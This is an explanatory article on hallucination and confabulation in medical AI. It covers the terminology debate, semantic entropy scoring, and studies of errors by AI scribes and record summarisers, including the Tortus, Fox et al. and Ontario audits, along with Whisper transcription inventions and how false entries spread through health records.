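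Michael Townsen Hicks and two other philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024. They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote that a liar must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, it intends to produce text that seems human. They call this "soft" bullshit, as opposed to "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to mislead someone about what the speaker is doing. They are less certain that ChatGPT produces the hard kind.

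The first case proves little by itself, because a rock has no intentions either. Hicks and colleagues answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like attempts to state facts. In their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

That last point is right about the process. An LLM produces correct and incorrect doses by the same method, so "hallucination" wrongly suggests a lapse from normal functioning. But "bullshit" is useless for counting errors. If a tool writes 50 statements about a patient and two are false, the term applies to all 50, and the hospital still needs a word for the two false ones. It is also debatable whether a medical LLM is indifferent to truth in every relevant sense, since developers use human feedback partly to make answers more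 accurate.

Pantsar and Fabry also reject "bullshit" and ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. For many purposes, we would probably not lose much. "Mistake" would cover the wrong dose of metformin, but not a family history that a scribe added without any basis and that happened to be true. "Unsupported statement" would not convey that the error is hard to spot. "Hallucination" therefore remains useful as the broad term, as long as nobody takes it as a theory of how the software works.

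### The broad sense, and NIST's definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the term "confabulation" for its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which lists 12 risks of generative AI. The framework defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" by which "users may be misled or deceived". It treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. A footnote records complaints that both names attribute human characteristics to software, but it does not discuss whether "confabulation" does too.

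NIST's longer explanation also counts output as confabulation if it departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. The definition therefore covers self-contradiction as well as failures of faithfulness and factuality, the terms used for summaries. NIST's medical example is a confabulated summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

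Some doctors use the word just as broadly. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) use "confabulations" to mean coherent, confident and incorrect statements. They expect clinicians to recognize this term better than "hallucinations", the word AI specialists use. They asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan looked thorough but recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment. A randomized trial had found that starting this early increases deaths.

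Schwartz and colleagues then asked GPT-4, a newer model, to assess the plan, and it approved. They also asked when HIV treatment should begin. GPT-4 repeated the two-week advice and cited a World Health Organization guideline that recommends against that timing.

### Wrong and arbitrary answers

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should be irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that sets the random draws used to pick tokens.

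Their medical example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a form of the protein KRAS with a mutation called G12C. Given identical instructions each time, an LLM sometimes correctly answered G12C and sometimes answered G12D, a different mutation. A doctor who saw only the second answer couldn't tell that another run would have given the first.

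Farquhar and colleagues separate such errors from three others that can look the same. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. It may produce false statements because training rewarded them. Or it may fail systematically at some kind of reasoning. They think calling all of these "hallucination" is unhelpful, because they have different mechanisms and so need different treatment.

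The advice to start HIV treatment early in the meningitis plan is a confabulation in NIST's sense, but it may not be one in the Oxford sense. Two models gave the same advice in separate conversations, which looks more like a consistent error than a random one. Perhaps they repeated the usual recommendation to start HIV drugs promptly, which has an exception for this infection. To tell whether the error is consistent, one would have to ask each model the same question many times.

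This makes the narrow sense unusual among definitions of AI error. An expert can tell whether an answer is wrong by reading it, but telling whether it is arbitrary requires knowing what the model would have written on other runs. Self-contradiction, which NIST includes, appears within one conversation, so a careful reader can find it.

A low temperature does not remove the problem either. As with the metformin dose, it only makes the model repeat its most likely answer, which here could be G12D, only slightly ahead of the alternatives.

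### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is a score that Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford designed to detect arbitrary answers. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. Researchers had already calculated it over the exact wording of answers, but that counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. Farquhar and colleagues calculate it over meanings, so the two count as the same answer.

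The software asks the same model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 because a low temperature would hide the variation they wanted to measure.

The software groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" go in one group, and "G12D" goes in another. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in most of the tests, judges whether answers match. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

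The simplest way to calculate the entropy is to use each group's share of the answers as its probability p. The entropy, in nats, is minus the sum of p × ln p over all the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm. The standard version uses token probabilities instead of counting answers, but the simple version performed about as well and works when a company does not reveal those probabilities.

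Suppose that six of ten answers have one meaning and four have another. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the score is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the only share is 1, and the score is 0 because ln 1 is 0. The table uses invented counts for the sotorasib question.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | What a reader should conclude |
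|---|---|---|
| 10 × G12C (correct) | 0 | The model is consistent |
| 10 × G12D (wrong) | 0 | The model is consistent |
| 6 × G12C, 4 × G12D | 0.67 | The answer is unreliable |
| 4 × G12C, 6 × G12D | 0.67 | The answer is unreliable |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 | The answer is close to arbitrary |

The method cannot detect the error in the second row. Ten identical wrong answers receive the same score as ten identical right ones, because the calculation never uses the correct answer. The third and fourth rows show a related limit. A score of 0.67 is a good reason to look the answer up, but it doesn't show which answer is right, and the majority may be wrong.

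The score would probably miss several of the medical errors discussed above. If a transcript has "Celebrex" where the doctor said "Celexa", an LLM using it is likely to write "Celebrex" in all ten drafts. If a retrieval tool finds an outdated guideline, it may give the outdated threshold ten times. A low score in these cases means that the model used its input consistently, and a clinician who takes it as a sign that the answer is true will be worse off than one who never saw the score.

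The software can also group answers wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave October 1, 1998. The software put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. In a medical answer, "low-dose aspirin" and "aspirin 81 mg" might cause the same problem. Whether they mean the same thing depends on whether the reader is learning about the drug or prescribing it.

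A clinical note contains many claims, so the method needs an extra stage for longer text. Farquhar and colleagues tested one on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Software split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and an LLM wrote questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the software averaged the entropies for each claim. For a scribe, the claim "takes metformin twice daily" would become "How often does the patient take metformin?", and the model would answer again from the transcript. Farquhar and colleagues did not test notes, but they expected others could adapt the method to summaries.

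### Test results and a 2026 successor

The main experiments in the 2024 paper tested whether high semantic entropy predicted wrong answers. They covered six versions of the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models and five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. The measure was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

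Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model to judge its own answer as true or false, 0.691 for entropy over exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four, but it still ranked about one pair in five wrongly.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small or old by current standards. They also apply more to chatbots than to scribes, because the researchers removed the background passages that came with some of the questions. With the passages, the models made too few errors to study. A scribe or record summariser always has a source, and many of its errors may come from misreading it.

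The measure also didn't quite match the definition, because it counted every wrong answer, whether arbitrary or consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower limit on how well the method finds confabulations. They infer that arbitrary errors were a major category, partly because semantic entropy performed better than the trained classifier, which can in principle detect other kinds of error too. The comparison is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show how many errors were arbitrary, since the classifier could also have done worse because it was poor at detecting errors of any kind.

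The paper's closest thing to a medical test was BioASQ, a set of life sciences questions. One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports fats. Llama 2 first linked it to the mTOR pathway, then on further runs gave it roles in cell movement, genetic recombination and the breakdown of fats. Semantic entropy correctly flagged the answer. The method should do well on this kind of question, because the model seems to have had little information and its guesses varied. BioASQ does not show how the method would perform on a patient with five diagnoses and an ambiguous drug list, where several different answers may be defensible and high entropy would not necessarily indicate an error.

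Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that the original method assigns each answer to exactly one group, so a single bad judgment or the order in which the software compares the answers can change the score. Their method gives every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, which combines closeness in meaning with whether each answer implies the other. An answer can then belong partly to several groups. For example, "aspirin 81 mg" could belong mostly to the same group as "low-dose aspirin" without being treated as identical to it.

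Li and Du also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order that sets how much rare meanings count. If nine answers share one meaning and a tenth has another, ordinary entropy is 0.33 nats, while Rényi entropy of order 2 (minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared shares) is 0.20. They apply the formula to a matrix built from the similarities rather than to these shares, but a higher order still makes rare meanings count less.

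They report that their scores are more stable than those of earlier methods and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially when there are few samples. Medical advice is one of their motivating examples, but their experiments used general question answering. A hospital would need to choose the setting carefully, because discounting rare answers removes noise but can also hide the one run in ten that names the wrong drug. If all ten runs name the same wrong drug, the new score is also zero.

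## False statements in clinical notes and patient histories

Errors in a clinical note are easier to study than errors in a chatbot's answer, because a recording or transcript shows what people said. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors compare 12,999 sentences from clinical notes with the consultations they described. They divided hallucinations into four types. A fabrication adds something that nobody said, a negation reverses a relevant fact, a contextual error mixes up unrelated topics, and a causality error supplies a cause that nobody gave.

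### How a history goes wrong

Fabricated details often appear where speech was inaudible to the software. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, so this entry could deprive a patient of a standard treatment. In another consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C's note recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

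Scribes B and C also wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone calls. On one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may have been accurate, since it could have come from the patient, but a later doctor will trust a colleague's examination more than a patient's description over the phone.

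An AI scribe can reverse a finding by omitting a single word. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a patient in England received a diagnosis of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, after an AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes the result as the summary of an MRI scan. "Null" is an unusual way to report a negative finding, which may be why the software omitted it.

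Both articles draw on reporting by the Guardian about Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient, probably the same one, who found a misdiagnosis in a summary, though it doesn't name the condition. The patient works in healthcare and recognized the mistake. Staff eventually corrected it but, according to the patient, called it a typo.

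AI scribes can also record a symptom as absent when the patient has it. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but Scribe C's note said that the patient had denied both. This kind of error is harder to notice than a false diagnosis of nerve damage, which gives the patient a reason to ask questions.

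Digital Trends lists other cases from Healthwatch, in which scribes confused similar drug names or left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. Healthwatch collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, so these cases show what kinds of error reach patients but not how often. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. In a separate Healthwatch survey, covered in Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, a quarter of adults said they had found mistakes in their records, whatever the cause.

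With contextual errors, someone may have said every word in the note, but about a different person, time or plan. Fox and colleagues give several examples:

- The maternal grandmother's cancer became the mother's. A mother's cancer usually counts for more when a doctor assesses inherited risk.
- An electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) that the patient still had to arrange with reception became one that the clinic had already done. A doctor who believes the note will not order it.
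- A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions.
- A doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note said that the patient had received this advice in the current consultation.

In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Notes from Scribes A and B recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into any published classification. It seems similar to the ECG error, since both notes recorded something as having happened when it had only been mentioned.

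*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes false statements in LLM summaries of calls between doctors about patients having a heart attack. Several times, the summary listed a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. The receiving hospital might then leave out a drug that the patient needed.

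That study also includes an example of an invented cause. A caller said that a patient had an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The summary added hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure. The doctors who rated the summary labeled this a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it, but they did not report it as inaccurate. Although the guess is sensible, a heart attack can also cause confusion by reducing blood flow to the brain, and a receiving team that reads a diagnosis may stop looking for other explanations.

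### The Tortus study

Asgari and colleagues counted these errors in 450 notes from 18 experiments, each of which produced notes for 25 consultations. Most of the consultations came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care appointments. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, with the temperature set to 0. The researchers gave it written transcripts, so the study did not measure speech recognition errors.

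The researchers recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements between the two doctors.

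Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained hallucinations (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. The types were unevenly common.

| Type | Hallucinated sentences | Share of 191 | Example from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | 43% | An aspirin allergy in place of an inaudible answer |
| Negation | 56 | 29% | "Null demyelination" recorded as demyelination |
| Contextual | 33 | 17% | A grandmother's cancer assigned to the mother |
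| Causality | 20 | 10% | Confusion attributed to liver failure |

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and the patient should do next. The paper gives figures of 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These look like shares of all 191 hallucinations, in which case about 40 of the 84 major ones would be in the plan. Fabrications and negations also appeared mainly in the plan. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the negations, because a reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which of two contradictory statements is true.

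The doctors also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) were wrongly left out of the notes. Only 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. More than half of these concerned the patient's current problem, about a third concerned past history, medications, allergies, or family and social history, and the rest concerned explanations and plans.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them are major. This is true of an individual error, but there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a patient whose note contained a major error was probably more likely to have something important left out than something false added. The hallucination and omission rates are also not directly comparable, because the first is a share of sentences in the notes and the second is a share of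 everything anyone said, including greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note.

The 1.47% rate is an average over 18 setups, some of which were failures. One setup produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and they used their own product's prompts as the baseline. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the claim that their method makes notes safe, but not a reason to dismiss the errors they reported in the kind of software their company makes.

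### How the prompt changed the errors

Every experiment used the same model, so together they show how much the results depend on the instructions alone. The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for five of the experiments.

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised structured prompt | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
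| 5: extract facts first | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 6: first version with fixed fields | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| 11: last version with fixed fields | 3 in total, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

In Experiment 3, the researchers told the model that every decision was "life or death" and that it must not add anything that wasn't in the transcript. In Experiment 8, they dropped the "life or death" warning and gave more specific instructions. The model had to include all important negative findings, state whether the patient had drug allergies, keep any quantities, and put only physical signs in the examination section. It could write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give the status of a problem.

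Major omissions fell by 58%. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, which the paper describes as a 75% reduction, but a difference of three in 25 notes could easily be chance. The researchers had aimed to change one thing at a time, but they changed the template and the style rules together, so it's unclear which one helped. The permission to write "unknown" probably contributed, since it gives the model something true to write in an empty field.

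Errors increased in Experiment 5, although the change it tested seemed just as reasonable. The researchers had the model break the transcript into short individual facts, a step they call atomization, before writing the note. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones from 5 to 29, and major omissions from 24 to 47. Asgari and colleagues considered the increase too large to justify a safety assessment.

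The study doesn't establish why this happened, but it is possibly because short facts lose their context. If a doctor says "we could try a thumb splint, actually no, a wrist brace", the list of facts may contain "thumb splint" and "wrist brace" with nothing to show that one replaced the other. Errors in the list also carry over into the note, as errors in a transcript do. This is a single result with an old model, and other ways of extracting facts might work better. Still, it is good evidence that developers should test a new step even when it seems obviously helpful.

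In four of Experiments 6 to 11, the model had to put its answer into fixed fields for a health record system. The fixed fields did not prevent false statements. Over successive versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none after the researchers added the same kind of detailed writing rules as in Experiment 8, but hallucinations barely changed. A new template-based method in Experiment 16 produced more major hallucinations and more minor omissions than Experiment 8 had.

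### The comparison with human notes

Asgari and colleagues say that their best prompts reduced major errors below the rate in notes written by people. They take the human rate from an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of one error and four omissions per note.

The comparison favors the LLM less than it seems to, because it counts only the LLM's major errors but human errors of any severity. With minor omissions included, Experiment 8 had 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, only slightly below the human figure of four. Experiment 11 had better results, with 54 omissions (2.2 per note) and three hallucinations (0.12 per note). But different people counted the errors in the two studies, and they may have applied different standards.

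Experiment 17 was a fairer test. Clinicians at the company wrote notes from transcripts, and the researchers checked them in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the LLM's and fewer omissions. This suggests that people also write things nobody said, which is unsurprising because many clinicians finish their notes from memory. The result doesn't support a general claim that the LLM was better, partly because doctors don't usually write notes from transcripts.

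### Three commercial scribes in 2026

The GPT-4 version in that study is now obsolete, so the 2026 work by Fox and colleagues is a better guide to the scribes doctors use. They tested three finished products, none of them their own, on 142 consultations: 57 from PriMock, 45 from a public set of American appointments and 40 they wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes, mostly in August 2026.

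The LLM Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in 12 passes, 11 of which each looked for a particular kind of failure. It proposed 13,678 candidates and judged 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then each tried to refute every candidate, and a third model settled any disagreements. This left 618 findings. Some described the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

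Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one verified error. The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. It was 43.4% on the PriMock consultations alone.

The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medications. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B's note gave the dose as 500 mg, half the intended amount. Scribe C recorded ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, as the blood pressure drug nifedipine. It also recorded Cetraben, a moisturizing cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

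The next largest group, with 93 findings, consisted of invented names and sexes. One note described a patient who had introduced himself as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Hospitals often connect a scribe to the patient's record, which would supply the name and sex, so these errors should be less common in practice. Some of the invented dates should also be less common. For example, one note said a pain began on August 9, 2026, because the patient had said "yesterday" and the researchers ran the recording in August. Without the identity and date errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

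Unlike the others, Scribe A repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis. These omissions accounted for 53 findings. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the resulting advice and no diagnosis. Scribe A did this with both of the note templates the researchers tested, so switching between them wouldn't have fixed the problem.

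The rate of 31.3% depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a fifth of the notes, 9.3% of candidate errors were accepted as errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error. This effect is larger than the one in the SOAP-note study.

Doctors' checks suggest that the strict standard misses real errors and accepts few false ones. A physician who was also an author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Neither knew which items the models had accepted. But they also upheld all 13 rejected candidates in their samples. Either the models had rejected real errors, or doctors tend to agree when an item is flagged as an error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

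Different instructions to reviewers may also explain why studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, but 23.1% of their own findings. Fox and colleagues can't show that different standards caused this gap, but they show that a change in standards can cause one this large. The figures of 1.47% of sentences in 2025 and 31.3% of notes in 2026 are therefore not evidence that scribes have become worse.

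### Ontario's procurement tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 AI scribe vendors for doctors and other health workers. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals from two provincial health organizations compared the resulting notes with the recordings.

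The scribes from all 20 approved vendors produced inaccurate notes. Nine scribes made up information or added steps to the treatment plan, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Some notes recorded that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient had anxiety, when neither was in the recordings. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

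The auditor's summary chart also lists six vendors with incomplete notes, but that figure includes only vendors that missed some or all of the patients' mental health problems in both tests. Seventeen vendors missed key details about these problems in at least one test. The counts for hallucinations and wrong drugs don't require errors in both tests, so 17 is the better number to compare with them, and by that measure omissions were the most widespread fault.

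These figures count the products that made a given kind of error at least once, so a vendor with one false statement counts the same as a vendor with ten. They do not measure the share of notes or sentences that were wrong, and two recordings per vendor are too few to estimate it.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred while officials were deciding which scribes to use. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* notes that he stressed they did not happen in appointments with patients. The tests do not show that anyone was harmed, but Supply Ontario approved these scribes, and doctors could then buy them. The tests may also have been easier than real work. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and only had to attest that they had not edited them, so a vendor could have run the recording several times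 and submitted the best result. The auditor found no proof that anyone did this, but recommended live demonstrations in future.

Accuracy was also worth only 20 of the 530 points used to choose vendors, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and because there was no minimum, a vendor could have scored zero and still been approved. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum but rejected the change in weighting.

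Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the tests are several years old and that newer systems are better. "Several years" seems too long, since the purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, but his main point is reasonable, because the tests are a poor guide to how a particular product performs now. However, Fox and colleagues' results show that commercial scribes were still producing notes with wrong drugs and invented findings in August 2026.

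### Errors in speech recognition

An AI scribe can also introduce errors during transcription, before the LLM starts to write. In 2023, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. *Careless Whisper* (2024) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about people.

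Most of the transcripts were accurate, and the recordings were not medical consultations, but Whisper invented more text for speakers with aphasia. Inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, and people with aphasia often pause for longer. A patient who has had a stroke may therefore be at greater risk of a false transcript. One patient with a communication disability wrote to Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. This is only one account, but it is consistent with the finding.

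The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, a company that sells an AI medical scribe, was already using a version of Whisper and erasing the original recordings. Without the recordings, a doctor who suspects that a sentence in the transcript was invented has no audio to check it against.

These results are now two to three years old, and speech recognition has improved since. The 2026 scribe audit gives some idea of the errors that remain. Scribes B and C processed recordings, while Scribe A received a finished transcript. Only B and C recorded false denials of swelling and redness, and only they entered corrupted or unmeasured values as vital signs. In one case, Scribe C entered a temperature the patient had taken at home as an observed measurement of 13.7°C. That value is impossible for someone able to attend a consultation and is probably a speech recognition error.

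Speech recognition may not explain the higher error rates of B and C, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these results. The scribes also use different software to write the note, and most of the gap between them disappears under the lenient review standard. A proper test of speech recognition's effect would give the same scribe the recording in one run and a correct transcript in another.

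Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, so it had no evidence on whether the approved AI scribes work equally well for patients with different accents.

### Record summarisers

Record summarisers work from existing notes, so they don't make speech-recognition errors, but they have far more text to condense. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of written comments from 10 physicians who used one. Most comments were positive. When physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. However, one summary changed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe". This error could change the patient's treatment, because severe stenosis can lead to an operation to replace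 the valve.

A pilot at Stanford had similar results. TechTarget describes a 10-week trial in which software built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays every night for 11 doctors. An epocrates account of what appears to be the same pilot puts missing information at 25%, factual mistakes at 20% and invented content at 2%. Rewriting the prompt would not fix some of the omissions, because the missing information concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the notes.

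In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, an AI tool summarized 100 hospital admissions. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, junior doctors edited the AI summaries less than those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more mistakes in the AI summaries.

The largest of these evaluations is a preprint that Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes it. The researchers studied 706 summaries that a tool from Epic, a supplier of health record systems, produced for 445 hospital encounters at seven hospitals. They built software to split each summary into individual facts and look for hallucinations.

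The checker was developed on 30 summaries and validated on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations.

This rate is much higher than the 1.47% in Asgari and colleagues' notes, but the task is harder and the units differ, because one sentence can contain several facts. The checker also adds uncertainty, since it disagreed with the physicians on about nine of the 295 facts. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the other summaries, and all in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%. Five summaries are also a small sample for judging a checker used on 671. Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but a hallucination in this sense could also be a distorted fact, such as the wrong severity of a valve problem.

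The summariser used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes contain a lot of repetition, and a good summary of a long stay might need only a few of them, so Yesil Science is too quick to call this cherry-picking. To find out how much the tool missed, someone would have to compare the summaries with the unused notes. Still, a doctor who wrongly assumes that the software has read the whole record may not look for an allergy or a diagnosis that appears only in the other 94%.

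The researchers also had the tool summarize the same encounter again. Of 385 pairs of summaries, 32.7% were identical in wording and 37.9% in meaning. This resembles the arbitrary variation that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, except that a summary can change without becoming false, such as when one version mentions an old fracture and the other leaves it out. Two doctors who open the same record on the same day could still receive different histories.

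### How a false entry spreads

The studies above cover only the first note or summary. The invented aspirin allergy illustrates what happens afterwards, which follows from how health records work.

If the doctor signs the note without noticing the aspirin allergy, the allergy becomes a statement in the doctor's name, and nothing in the note shows that the patient's answer was inaudible. If someone then adds the allergy to the patient's allergy list, an ordinary prescribing alert will warn against aspirin.

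The next doctor may then copy the allergy into a new note. Many record systems have a "copy forward" function, which starts a new note with the text of an old one. Catholic Health's *Discharging the (Old) Discharge Summary* attributes incoherent discharge summaries to this function, and clinicians were repeating each other's mistakes with it long before generative AI. If a referral letter repeats the allergy too, the record has three documents that mention it, and a reader may take them for three separate confirmations when they all come from one inaudible answer.

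A record summariser makes this error harder to notice. It reads the three documents and writes "allergic to aspirin", perhaps with a link to the most recent one. A faithfulness check will not catch the error because the summary matches the record.

Correcting the first note does not correct the copies. A summariser that uses only a few notes may also pick up the error and miss the correction. As a rough illustration, suppose a record has 100 notes, one with the false allergy and one that corrects it, and the software picks six at random. If the false note is among the six, there is a 5 in 99 chance, or about 5%, that the correction is too. Real summarisers do not choose at random. One that favours recent notes would be more likely to pick the correction, but also more likely to pick a recent copy of the error.

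Patients are sometimes the only people who can stop an error from being carried forward in their records, because they know whether they have ever had a reaction to aspirin. Healthwatch England heard from several patients who found errors that a health professional had missed, and it warns that such errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice them. The patient with the false diagnosis had access to the summary and enough medical training to understand it. Someone without either would probably first learn of an invented aspirin allergy in an emergency department, when a doctor asks about it or avoids the drug.

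## Flawed reasoning in diagnoses and outcome predictions

A prediction is harder to correct than a false entry in a medical record, because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A patient who has never reacted to aspirin can say that the allergy in her record is false. Even after the outcome of a prediction is known, one patient's outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a decision-support tool gives a man a 20% risk of dying within 30 days of an operation, and he dies. A 20% risk means that about one in five such patients will die, so his death is very weak evidence of an error and does not show that the tool hallucinated.

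Diagnosis differs from outcome prediction because the patient already has the disease or doesn't. If a tool diagnoses pneumonia and a scan then shows a blood clot in the lung, the tool was wrong, though a careful doctor with the same information might have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues' broad definition would still count the tool's error as a medical hallucination.

The FDA scientists' definition has a different problem, which is that it needs a correct output for comparison. For a diagnosis, this is the disease the patient has. For a risk estimate, nobody can observe the correct output in a single patient, because the patient either dies or survives. Evaluators can still test the estimates across many patients, or look for faults in the reasoning in a single output.

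### Calibration over many patients

Risk estimates are well calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates imply. Among 100 patients with a 20% estimated risk of death, about 20 should die. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p is the risk. Here it is 4, so 12 to 28 deaths would be unremarkable. Thirty-five would be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. With only ten patients, four deaths would not be surprising.

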